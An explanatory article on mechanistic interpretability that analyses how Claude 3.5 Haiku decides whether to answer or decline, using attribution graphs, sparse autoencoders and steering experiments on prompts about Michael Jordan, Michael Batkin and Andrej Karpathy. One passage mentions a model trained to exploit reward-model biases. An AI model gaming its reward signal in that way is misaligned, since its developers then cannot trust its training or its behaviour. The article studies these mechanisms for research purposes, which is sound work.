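# Default-and-inhibit circuits in language models: hallucination, refusal and entity recognition

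## How researchers find circuits inside a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and a circuit is a group of components inside it whose interactions produce a particular behaviour. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answers "Basketball". When it is asked the same about Michael Batkin, an obscure name, it apologises and says it can find no definitive record of such a sports figure. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this difference to a circuit in which declining to answer is the default and recognising a known name suppresses it.

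Other behaviours look similar from the outside, such as refusing harmful requests and responding with denials when people ask about the model's internal states. All of these may come from one mechanism, from separate circuits with the same wiring pattern, or from different mechanisms that only produce similar behaviour.

Researchers find circuits inside a language model using methods from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field at length.

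### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs one new token at a time. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between token positions, so the vector at the end of a question can include information about a name in the middle. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a block of neurons that processes each position separately.

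Both parts add their output to the vector they received. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write this, for layer $l$ at one token position, roughly as

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big)$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads. The vector at each position is therefore a running sum of everything that earlier layers have written there. Researchers call it the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable token. Because everything is addition, one component can counteract another by adding a vector that points the opposite way.

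### Features and sparse autoencoders

A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units to study. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons as a direction in activation space. A feature is such a direction, found by a trained dictionary, that responds to a recognisable property of the text. Dunefsky and colleagues describe a feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that responds most strongly to word fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". It appears to respond to Polish and similar surnames.

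The dictionary usually comes from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train on the model's activations. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, use this version:

$$a(x) = \text{JumpReLU}_\theta\big(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \text{SAE}(x) = a(x)W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}} \approx x$$

The encoder, on the left, turns the residual-stream vector $x$ into a much longer list $a(x)$ with one activation per feature. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction, a row of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results to rebuild $x$. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the number of active features, so only a few are active on any token.

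JumpReLU outputs zero for anything below the threshold $\theta$ and leaves larger values unchanged, so a feature's activation is either zero or positive. If something suppresses a feature completely, its activation is zero, just as it would be if nothing had switched the feature on. This is much of why defaults are hard to identify.

Researchers name a feature after reading the passages on which it is most active, so a label such as "unknown name" is an interpretation. The dictionaries themselves are also open to doubt. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on synthetic data with known features. In the more realistic of their two settings, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real activations, dictionaries with some parts frozen at random values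 scored about as well as fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a model's facts).

Dictionaries can also change from one training run to the next. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that on average 47 of the 50 most important features for GPT-2 had no match in a second run. They traced this to one dominant direction in the activations, which each run reconstructs from different features. Google's Gemma 2 models largely avoid the problem, with 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurring in the two sizes tested. This is somewhat reassuring about the work of Ferrando and colleagues, who mainly used Gemma 2, although Delisle and Tan measured recurrence in their own dictionaries. A feature's existence and label are therefore fairly weak evidence. An intervention that changes behaviour is stronger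 evidence because it shows that the direction has an effect, whether or not it is a unit the model itself uses.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the residual stream at one point and leaves open how an MLP turned earlier features into later ones. A transcoder fills that gap. It has the same encoder-and-decoder form, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, and so can stand in for the MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ on the same token is then a simple product:

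$$z_i \,\big(d_i \cdot e_j\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ on this prompt, $d_i$ is the direction it writes, and $e_j$ is the direction feature $j$ responds to. The dot product of $d_i$ and $e_j$ is fixed once training ends. It can be negative even though activations cannot, so an active feature inhibits feature $j$ when its output points against $e_j$.

The work on Haiku uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version trained for Haiku in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so it doesn't capture a good deal of the computation.

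### Reading an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram that shows, for one prompt and one output token, which features raised or lowered other features and the output. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from a smaller, 18-layer research model, which completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% probability.

The researcher first picks the target token, here "basketball", and builds a replacement for the model that is valid only on this prompt. Transcoder features replace the MLPs, and error nodes supply whatever the features fail to reconstruct. The researcher also freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, all at their values on this prompt. The replacement then reproduces the model's output exactly, and the direct effects of features on one another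 become linear. Each edge can be positive or negative and equals the source feature's activation times a weight. A feature's incoming edges add up to its value before the threshold.

In the Jordan example, the graph has two main routes. The words "plays" and "sport" activate features that promote the names of sports in general. Features for Michael Jordan activate basketball features, which have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to "football".

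Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph by ranking nodes by their total influence on the target over all paths and dropping the weakest. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group the remaining features that have similar roles by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling and grouping, so far for one model and 15 reference graphs.

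For default circuits, the most serious limitation is that the standard graph contains only active features. Suppose a feature receives +5 from one source and −7 from another. The sum is −2, which the threshold turns into zero, so the graph omits both the feature and the inhibition that silenced it, even if that feature's silence is the crucial event on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues work around this by comparing contrasting prompts. They find features that are active for Michael Batkin, add them to the Michael Jordan graph, and look at what inhibits them there. This only works if researchers already suspect what to compare.

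Another limitation is that attention is frozen, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced Haiku's answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how the model had picked 1945. Error nodes can also hide the explanation. In the graph for a garbled request for malware, nearly every node on the garbled words was an error node. Features are also often narrower than the concept of interest. In a set of twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve.

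The replacement may also compute its answer differently from the original, and the evidence on this is mixed. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. But when Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the 18-layer model and its replacement in the same way, the two responses matched reasonably well one layer later and diverged over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their published cases as existence proofs. A graph from Haiku therefore shows that a mechanism can operate on certain prompts, but not how common it is.

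Other groups can now run the method. Anthropic released a library for models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia, which hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

### Steering and ablation

A graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by changing that model's activations. Steering adds a chosen direction $d$ to the residual stream with some strength $\alpha$:

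$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

A negative $\alpha$ pushes activations in the opposite direction. In ablation, the researcher instead removes a feature by setting its activation to zero, or removes the direction $d$ by editing the weights so that no component can write along it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out how researchers usually interpret ablation and steering. Ablation suggests that a feature is necessary for a behavior on the prompts tested, and steering suggests that it is sufficient in a given context, but either inference can be wrong.

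Ablation tends to understate a feature's role. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues knocked out an attention layer and found that another attention layer's effect increased to compensate. Redundancy has a similar result. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that when several features carry the same information, removing one leaves the others intact. So if ablating a single feature changes nothing, that is only weak evidence that the feature plays no role.

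Steering errs in the other direction. Ferrando and colleagues used steering strengths of 400 to 550, about twice the length of the residual-stream vector. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values because setting them to zero had too little effect. Interventions this large may put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces. Related experiments, which swap activations between prompts, can even flip a behaviour through a direction that the unmodified model does not use, an illusion that *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) recounts from earlier work.

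*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example. If changing some activations makes a model refuse, this is evidence that the intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not by itself show that researchers have found the mechanism behind ordinary refusals.

The method also nearly guarantees some confirmations. When researchers freeze attention, inhibiting a feature lowers the activation of the features it feeds directly, more or less by construction. The informative results are further downstream, especially changes in the model's output.

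### Base models, chat models and four terms

Developers first pretrain a base model on a large body of text, and it continues whatever text it receives. They then train it further, or finetune it, into a chat model that answers as an assistant. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the fragment "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the dialogue format, it continued with "Pickleball". They describe Haiku as operating as a base model here, which is an approximation because removing the format does not undo the finetuning. Gemma 2 allows a cleaner comparison because Google published both the base and chat versions. Ferrando and colleagues found directions using autoencoders trained on the base model, then used those directions to steer the chat model.

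A *hallucination* is a fluent, confident answer that is false or unsupported. Finetuning reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. For example, when asked in dialogue format for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write.

In a *knowledge refusal*, the model declines because it lacks the information, as in the reply about Batkin. Some papers call this epistemic abstention. In a *safety refusal*, the model declines because it treats the request as harmful or forbidden. For example, Haiku will not write an advertisement for cleaning with a mixture of bleach and ammonia, which produces a toxic gas, though it will write one for either alone.

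*Entity recognition* is a model's internal detection of whether it can recall facts about a name. In Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found one feature that is active on "Michael Jordan" and another that is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it, as in the Karpathy error.

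## Telling a suppressed default from a triggered response

Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan and declines one about Michael Batkin, and at least two wirings would produce this behaviour. In a default-and-inhibit circuit, the push to decline is on from the start, and recognising Jordan turns it off. In a triggered response, the push is off until the model detects that Batkin is unfamiliar. One formula covers both:

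$$r = \max(0,\; b + uU - wK)$$

Here $r$ is the strength of the refusal, roughly the activation of a feature that promotes declining. $K$ is a "known" signal, equal to 1 when the model recognises the name and 0 otherwise. $U$ is an "unknown" signal, equal to 1 when the model registers the name as unfamiliar. The constant $b$ raises $r$ by the same amount whatever the name, and the weights $u$ and $w$ set how much each signal affects $r$. The sum and the threshold work as they do for a transcoder feature.

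A pure default-and-inhibit circuit has $b=1$, $u=0$ and $w=1$, so $r = 1-K$. A pure triggered response has $b=0$, $u=1$ and $w=0$, so $r = U$.

| Situation | $K$ | $U$ | $r$, default-and-inhibit | $r$, triggered response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known name | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown name | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither signal present | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both signals present | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Known name, after removing $K$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
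| Unknown name, after removing $U$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If every name produces exactly one of the two signals, $1-K$ and $U$ are always equal, so asking the model about more names cannot distinguish the wirings. $1-K$ and $U$ differ only when both signals are absent or both are present. The interventions in the last two rows produce the "neither signal present" state without changing the prompt. This is useful because ordinary prompts with neither signal are hard to find, and harder to verify when the dictionary may have missed a feature.

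The two mechanisms imply different causes of hallucination. In a default-and-inhibit circuit, the model hallucinates only if a "known" signal is active when it shouldn't be. If declining to answer is instead a triggered response, a missing "unknown" signal is enough, so the model will guess whenever its detector fails to flag something unfamiliar.

Biologists face the same ambiguity with genes. *The relation between crosstalk and gene regulation form revisited* (Grah and Friedlander, 2020) describes genes that are off by default until an activator protein binds to them, and genes that are on until a repressor binds. Either arrangement can give the same response to a signal, but they differ when the regulator breaks. In the model analysed in *Competition and evolutionary selection among core regulatory motifs in gene expression control* (Gyorgy, 2023), cells with a broken activator never make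 the gene's product, even when they need it, while cells with a broken repressor make it all the time. Removing $K$ or $U$ from a language model is the same kind of experiment.

### What a comparison of two prompts can miss

Researchers usually start by comparing a known name with an unknown one. Before the threshold, refusal strength is $b+u$ on the unknown name and $b-w$ on the known one, and the difference is

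$$(b+u) - (b-w) = u + w.$$

The constant push cancels, and the two weights appear only as a sum. That sum is 1 for both wirings in the table, so this comparison can't distinguish them.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the method misses components that do the same thing on both prompts being compared. Researchers save activations from a run on one prompt, paste them into a run on another, and look at how the output changes. With the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching finds components that handle the two politicians. It misses whatever makes the model answer with a country, because that part is the same in both runs. Patching would likewise miss a push to decline that is present in every dialogue.

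A measurement on real models runs into a similar difficulty. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten chat models on answerable and unanswerable questions. They took the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest logit among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". This margin splits into

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x)$$

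where $v_k$ is the contribution of one attention head or MLP, positive if it favours answering, and $\kappa$ collects bias and embedding terms. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases on average.

The constant push $b$ includes more than $\kappa$ with its sign reversed. A head that contributes the same amount on every prompt is also part of $b$, though the equation counts it under $v_k$. Nguyen and colleagues also label components by how their contributions differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, which they point out isn't the same as the absolute sign of a contribution. We therefore can't tell from the labels alone which way a model leans before any evidence arrives. It could lean towards answering, in which case $b$ is negative and the model refuses only if $U$ is large enough to overcome it.

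The margin also reflects the competition between refusing and answering, which the formula omits. On a known name, the push to decline might stay at full strength but be outweighed by a much stronger push for "Basketball". The output would then look like that of a suppressed default, even though nothing had suppressed it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately, since a change in their difference can come from either one. Measuring the refusal features directly also helps, because in a default-and-inhibit circuit their activity should drop for known names.

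### Mixed and nested circuits

A circuit can have all three terms, for example with $b=0.5$, $u=0.5$ and $w=1$. A known name still gives 0 and an unknown name still gives 1. With neither signal present, $r$ is 0.5, so removing $K$ from a known name or $U$ from an unknown one also gives 0.5. With both present, $r$ is 0.

Whether 0.5 is enough for the model to decline depends on how strong the competing answer is. If declining requires 0.4, removing $K$ produces a refusal and removing $U$ doesn't prevent one, so the circuit looks like a pure default. If declining requires 0.6, both results reverse and the same circuit looks triggered. Counting refusals is therefore a poor way to tell the wirings apart. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer logit difference, because an all-or-nothing measure can make a real contributor look irrelevant, or make one contributor among many look decisive.

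The threshold also affects which experiments work. At 0.4, either $b$ or $U$ is enough to cause refusal, so the circuit is an OR gate and removing only one changes nothing. At 0.6, refusal needs both, so the circuit is an AND gate and restoring only one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that removal finds every input to an AND gate but can miss the inputs to an OR gate, while restoration has the opposite weakness. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a version of this result and adds a third type, the ADDER gate, whose inputs both methods recover. Researchers don't know in advance which gate a circuit contains, so they need both kinds of experiment.

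The combination $b=0$, $u=1$, $w=1$ is easier to mistake for a default. The model declines only when it detects an unfamiliar name, but a "known" signal can suppress the refusal. An attribution graph for this circuit could contain a genuine inhibitory edge, and adding $K$ to an unknown name would stop the refusal. Refusal is still not the default, because $r$ is 0 when neither signal is present.

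When both signals are present, the outcome depends on the relative sizes of all three terms, and existing results differ. Lindsey and colleagues activated "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt, but this was apparently not enough to make Haiku decline. Ferrando and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with their unknown-entity feature and got almost 100% refusal across all the entity types they tested. The same kind of steering also made a model decline a question about a well-known basketball player.

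These results are less contradictory than they look. With $K=1$, the formula gives a refusal whenever

$$U > \frac{w-b}{u},$$

so if $u$ is above zero, a large enough $U$ will always produce one. The table assumes $U=1$, whereas the very strong steering in Gemma corresponds to a much higher value. The Gemma result is good evidence that an "unknown" signal can drive refusal in that model. It says little about whether there is also a constant push.

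In a nested circuit, $U$ is itself a default that $K$ suppresses:

$$U = \max(0,\; n - K)$$

where $n$ is 1 whenever the prompt contains a name. Suppose refusal depends only on $U$, so that the final step is an ordinary triggered response. For any prompt with a name, $U = 1-K$ and therefore $r = 1-K$, exactly as in the default-and-inhibit circuit. If a researcher removes $K$ from a known name, $U$ comes back and the refusal follows. What gives the nested circuit away is direct intervention on $U$. Removing it from an unknown name stops the refusal, and forcing it on for a known name produces one.

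Haiku may combine this arrangement with a direct default. Lindsey and colleagues found that a generic feature for first names helps activate the "unknown name" features, and that general dialogue features also directly promote declining to answer.

A researcher can separate the two routes by removing $K$ from a known name while holding $U$ at zero. If the refusal returns, $K$ was suppressing a source of refusal other than $U$. If it doesn't, $K$ probably acted through $U$. This is a form of path patching, which restricts an intervention on one component to its effect on a chosen target. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching can't distinguish a component that acts through an intermediary from one that acts directly while the intermediary boosts or dampens its effect.

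### A default belongs to a class of prompts

The push $b$ is constant only over some range of prompts. Suppose it comes from features that respond to the dialogue format, so that

$$b = \beta A$$

with $A=1$ in every assistant dialogue and $A=0$ in plain text. Among dialogues, refusal is then a default. Over all text, the same wiring is a triggered response and the dialogue format is the trigger. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that a response is the default is incomplete until it names the class of prompts. This would also fit Haiku's "Pickleball" completion for Batkin, since in plain text the push to decline would be missing altogether.

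Researchers can measure how constant such a push is. Lindsey and colleagues did this in a separate model, which other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models (models that score responses during training). One feature representing those biases was active on all 100 short prompts in dialogue format, but on only one of them without the format. Five related features were active on 100%, 19%, 68%, 92% and 100% of the dialogues, and on at most 3% of the plain versions. These features are unrelated to refusal, but they show that training can tie a feature to the dialogue format almost without exception, though not every such tie is constant. The feature that was active on 19% of dialogues is not a default for dialogues, though it might be one for some narrower class.

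If the class of prompts is too narrow, even a purely triggered response can count as a default. For example, a refusal triggered by unfamiliar names is always on among prompts that contain one. The class therefore has to be defined by something other than the possible trigger, such as the dialogue format or the presence of any name.

Researchers can also estimate $b$, which cancels when they compare two names, by posing the same question in dialogue and in plain text. For an unknown name, the formula gives $b+u$ in dialogue and $u$ in plain text, so the difference is $b$. In practice this estimate is rough, because the format affects more than the push to decline, possibly including $U$ itself.

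### Four tests

For a stated class of prompts, evidence for a default-and-inhibit circuit should meet four tests:

1. A push towards the response is present when there is no specific evidence for or against it.
2. The signal that supposedly suppresses the response has an inhibitory link to it, directly or through other features.
3. The response returns when researchers remove that signal.
4. The response disappears when researchers add that signal to a prompt that lacks it.

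The circuits above would do as follows:

| Circuit | Push without evidence | Inhibitory link | Returns after removing $K$ | Disappears after adding $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default-and-inhibit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Triggered response | No | No | No | No |
| Triggered response with a veto | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mixed ($b=0.5$, $u=0.5$, $w=1$) | Half strength | Yes | Half strength | Yes |
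| Nested | Yes, if there is a name | Yes, through $U$ | Yes | Yes |

The veto circuit passes two of the four tests, so an inhibitory edge and a successful steering experiment aren't enough to establish a suppressed default. Researchers have run nearly all four on a behaviour unrelated to names, a model's default "no" when asked whether it detects a concept injected into its activations. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the features behind the "no" are most active when there is no injection, and ablating the features that inhibit them roughly doubles the activity of the main "no" feature.

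Each test can mislead. An apparent push without evidence may come from an "unknown" feature that the dictionary failed to capture, so it helps to trace the push to a source that doesn't depend on the name. A refusal that survives the removal of $U$ is also ambiguous, because backup components may make up for the loss (the Hydra effect). Heimersheim and Nanda note that backups compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution.

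Removing only part of $K$ can fail to bring back a real default. Suppose $b=1$ and $w=3$, and two features each carry half of $K$. If a researcher ablates one of them, the sum is $1-1.5=-0.5$, and the refusal stays at zero until the researcher ablates the other too.

Researchers can also make the opposite error and infer a default where none exists. Setting $K$ to a negative value, as they often did with features in Haiku, actively pushes towards refusal. In the veto circuit, setting $K=-1$ on a known name gives $r=1$, even though that circuit has no default. A refusal that returns when $K$ is set to zero, or to its value on an unknown name, is therefore much better evidence of a default than one that appears only when $K$ is negative.

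## The known-answer circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced Haiku's circuit by asking it "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word." and the same question about Michael Jordan. They labelled and grouped the features in each graph before intervening on any of them. The order matters because researchers who have already seen the results can easily find labels that fit them.

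### The Batkin and Jordan graphs

The Batkin graph shows how Haiku produces the first token of its reply, the "I" in "I apologize". Features related to sports activate features that promote the names of sports, which pushes Haiku somewhat toward guessing. A parallel pathway promotes the apology much more strongly. Haiku starts a refusal with 99.7% probability and answers "Chess", the most likely sport, with 0.01% probability.

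The apology pathway runs through the "can't answer" features, which are active on passages where the assistant questions the premise of a question or admits that it has too little information. On the Batkin prompt, two kinds of features activate them, one of which is active on almost any dialogue between a human and an assistant. The direct link from these dialogue features to the "can't answer" features is the main reason Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku declines by default.

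The other input comes from the "unknown name" features. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a generic feature for first names both activate these features, so they may also be on by default whenever a prompt contains a name.

On ordinary text, the "unknown name" features are active on last names in general. Lindsey and colleagues linked them to unfamiliarity because of their connections in the circuit, so citing the label as independent evidence that the circuit detects unfamiliar names would be somewhat circular. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that broad labels such as "unknown entity" group together features with more specialised roles at different depths of the model.

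On the Jordan prompt, features for Michael Jordan activate a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features, which I'll call known-answer features.

The known-answer features are active when someone asks the assistant about people or things it is likely to know. Both they and the Jordan features have negative edges to "can't answer", and the known-answer features also inhibit "unknown name". As a result, "can't answer" and "unknown name" are each at 10% or less of their levels on the Batkin prompt, and Haiku answers "Basketball" with 99.9% probability.

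The known-answer features are still active for Batkin, at 28% of their level for Jordan. The "known" signal therefore varies in degree, unlike $K$ in the simple formula, which is either 1 or 0.

### The interventions and their results

Lindsey and colleagues then changed one group at a time. The strengths below are multiples of the features' normal activations.

| Prompt | Group changed | Strength | Most likely start of the reply |
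|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | – | Refusal 99.7% |
| Batkin | Known-answer | +5× | Chess 51%, Tennis 14%, Hockey 9%, refusal 9% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" | −20× | Chess 88%, refusal about 1% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" | −10× | Chess 39%, Tennis 11.5%, Hockey 7% |
| Jordan | None | – | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | Known-answer | −20× | 91% on a token leading to words such as "Hypothetical", "Playoffs" and "Underspecified" |
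| Jordan | "Unknown name" | +20× | Basketball 99% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" | +20× | Refusal 54%, Basketball 34%, "None" 11% |

The Batkin results fit the proposed circuit well. Promoting the known-answer features cut both "unknown name" and "can't answer" to about a third of their original levels or less, and Haiku named a sport it had no evidence for. Chess was the top answer in all three interventions. It was already the most likely sport before any intervention, so the guess apparently already existed, and weakening the refusal allowed Haiku to give it.

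The Jordan results are more mixed. Promoting "can't answer" made a refusal the most likely reply, which is good evidence that these features push Haiku to decline. Inhibiting the known-answer features led to the stranger replies "Hypothetical", "Underspecified" and "Playoffs". Only the first two suggest uncertainty, and none is the apology that Haiku gives for Batkin under the same one-word instruction. The intervention still raised the activity of both refusal-related groups, one to 30% of its Batkin level and the other to 300%.

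The clearest failure came from steering the "unknown name" features. At +20×, "can't answer" was at only 8% of its Batkin level, and Haiku still answered "Basketball". Stronger steering broke the model before it produced a refusal. Yet inhibiting the same features on the Batkin prompt had reduced "can't answer" to 7%. The Jordan features may suppress "can't answer" so strongly that extra input from "unknown name" can't bring it back above its threshold, or the link between "unknown name" and "can't answer" may be weaker than the Batkin result suggests.

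### What the high strengths imply

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that these strengths are very high compared with the features' activity on the original prompts. They conclude that the features and connections they identified are only part of the mechanism.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose that $b=w=1$ and $U=0$, and that the identified features carry only a share $f$ of the "known" signal. If researchers multiply those features by $m$ and leave the rest alone, the refusal strength is

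$$r = 1 - \big[(1-f) + fm\big] = f(1-m).$$

With $f=0.05$, setting the identified features to zero gives a refusal strength of 0.05, and restoring it fully would require setting them to −19×. The numbers are only an illustration, but we'd expect researchers to need −20× if most of the suppression came from features outside the group.

Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar in their 18-layer model on a prompt that it completes with the acronym "DAG". The group that promotes an "A" in the right position contained only one feature. Reversing that feature's activation barely changed the output, but multiplying it by −5 had a visible effect. A comparable group for "D" contained six features.

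The intervention method also partly explains the strengths in the table. It fixes the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so it misses whatever the features would have contributed in later layers. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several layers and keep the one with the largest effect. If the Haiku experiments followed this practice, the table shows the strengths needed at the most effective layer tried.

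At −20×, the known-answer features are also far outside their natural range, so "Playoffs" may reflect general disruption. The +5× result for Batkin is more convincing because the change was smaller and the effect on Haiku's output was specific.

### How the circuit does on the four tests

Haiku clearly passes the test for an inhibitory link, because the Jordan graph contains negative edges to "can't answer" from both the Jordan features and the known-answer features. Haiku also passes the test of adding the "known" signal, which cut the probability of a refusal for Batkin from 99.7% to 9%. The veto circuit passes both tests too, so the case for a default depends on the other two.

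The link from dialogue features to "can't answer" is good evidence that $b$, the push to decline that doesn't depend on the name, is above zero. It is less clear whether $b$ is large enough to cause a refusal by itself, because the "unknown name" features were also active on the prompts that Haiku declined. Lindsey and colleagues measured the reward-model features on a large set of ordinary dialogues, but they report no such measurement for "can't answer".

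Inhibiting the "unknown name" features for Batkin removed the refusal, but we can't tell from this how much of the refusal would survive without them, because at −20× those features push against refusing. Suppose the constant push supplied 90% of the refusal, with $b=0.9$ and $u=0.1$. Setting $U$ to zero would leave a refusal strength of 0.9, but setting it to −20 gives $0.9-2=-1.1$, which the threshold turns into zero.

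The remaining test is whether the refusal returns when researchers remove the "known" signal, and Haiku passes it only weakly. The "can't answer" features became more active, but the apology didn't return. The researchers also set the signal to a strength of −20× rather than zero, and a veto circuit could respond in much the same way to so large a negative value.

The evidence favours a default-and-inhibit circuit over a purely triggered response, mainly because of the link from dialogue features. It doesn't establish how much of the default comes from that link and how much comes through the "unknown name" features.

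### Why Haiku invented a paper for Karpathy

The same circuit may explain one of Haiku's hallucinations. When asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers behind the study, Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently name one. The graph resembled the one for Batkin. Dialogue features and two apparent "unknown name" features promoted "can't answer", and none of the known-answer features were active.

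Promoting the known-answer features changed the reply in stages. At +5×, Haiku described Batson as a researcher who had written several papers, but still declined to give a title. At +15×, it described him as an American author famous for "The Batson Principle", a work on ethical decision-making in business. At that strength, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features were both at zero.

This suggested to Lindsey and colleagues what might have happened with Andrej Karpathy, for whom Haiku named the ImageNet paper that he didn't write. They propose roughly the following steps:

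1. Haiku recognises Karpathy's name, which activates some of the known-answer features.
2. These features inhibit "unknown name" and "can't answer", so the push to decline is too weak to win.
3. Haiku then has to produce a title, and a famous deep-learning paper is a plausible guess for a deep-learning researcher.

The first step is the important one because it uses recognition as a proxy for knowledge of the answer. Despite their name, the known-answer features seem to respond to topics that Haiku is likely to have information about, whether or not it has found the answer to the question. A model that recognises Michael Jordan can almost certainly name his sport, but recognising a researcher is much weaker evidence that it can name one of their papers. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the circuit that estimates whether Haiku can answer a question may be separate from the one that computes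 the answer.

This explanation was tested by inhibiting the known-answer features on the Karpathy prompt. At −5×, "unknown name" and "can't answer" rose to 63% and 32% of their reference levels, though it is unclear which figure belongs to which. At −10×, they rose to 80% and 57%, and Haiku declined to answer. This is fairly good evidence that the known-answer features helped to prevent a refusal, though the effect again required large negative values.

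Oddly, though, that refusal included a question about which papers the user had in mind and a statement that Karpathy had written many influential ones, but no admission that Haiku didn't know any. The intervention seems to have changed whether Haiku answered, but not whether it recognized Karpathy.

In a longer reply printed in the paper, Haiku names the ImageNet paper, then corrects itself and offers "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write. Inhibiting known-answer features couldn't have added that title to the model's memory, so Haiku must already have stored at least one correct answer. The initial mistake may therefore have been a failure to retrieve the right title rather than a complete lack of knowledge. The proposed circuit could still explain why Haiku didn't decline to answer.

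Before any intervention, all three feature groups, including the known-answer features, were at 16% or less of their reference levels on the Karpathy prompt, which Haiku answered. On the Batkin prompt, the known-answer features were at 28%, yet Haiku declined to answer. If the two sets of percentages use the same scale, known-answer activity alone can't explain why Haiku answered one question and not the other.

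The Karpathy levels look rather like the case where neither signal is present. In that case, the model would refuse if refusal were a pure default, but not if refusal had to be triggered. Features outside the identified groups may have suppressed "can't answer" instead. On the Jordan prompt, features specific to Jordan inhibit "can't answer" directly, and Karpathy may have similar features, but Lindsey and colleagues don't identify any, so this is a guess.

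### What one case says about other hallucinations

The Karpathy example shows that a misfiring "known" signal can contribute to a hallucination, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues attribute "at least some hallucinations" to misfires and describe their results as claims about specific examples. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* went further, presenting the misfire as the reason models may give false information about well-known people while declining questions about obscure ones.

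Some behavioural evidence supports that broader pattern. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compares how a panel of models responds to names that vary in how widely models recognise them. Refusals were common for groups of people whom few models recognised, and close to zero for those whom nearly all recognised. We would expect this trend if recognition suppresses refusal, but also if unfamiliar names trigger it.

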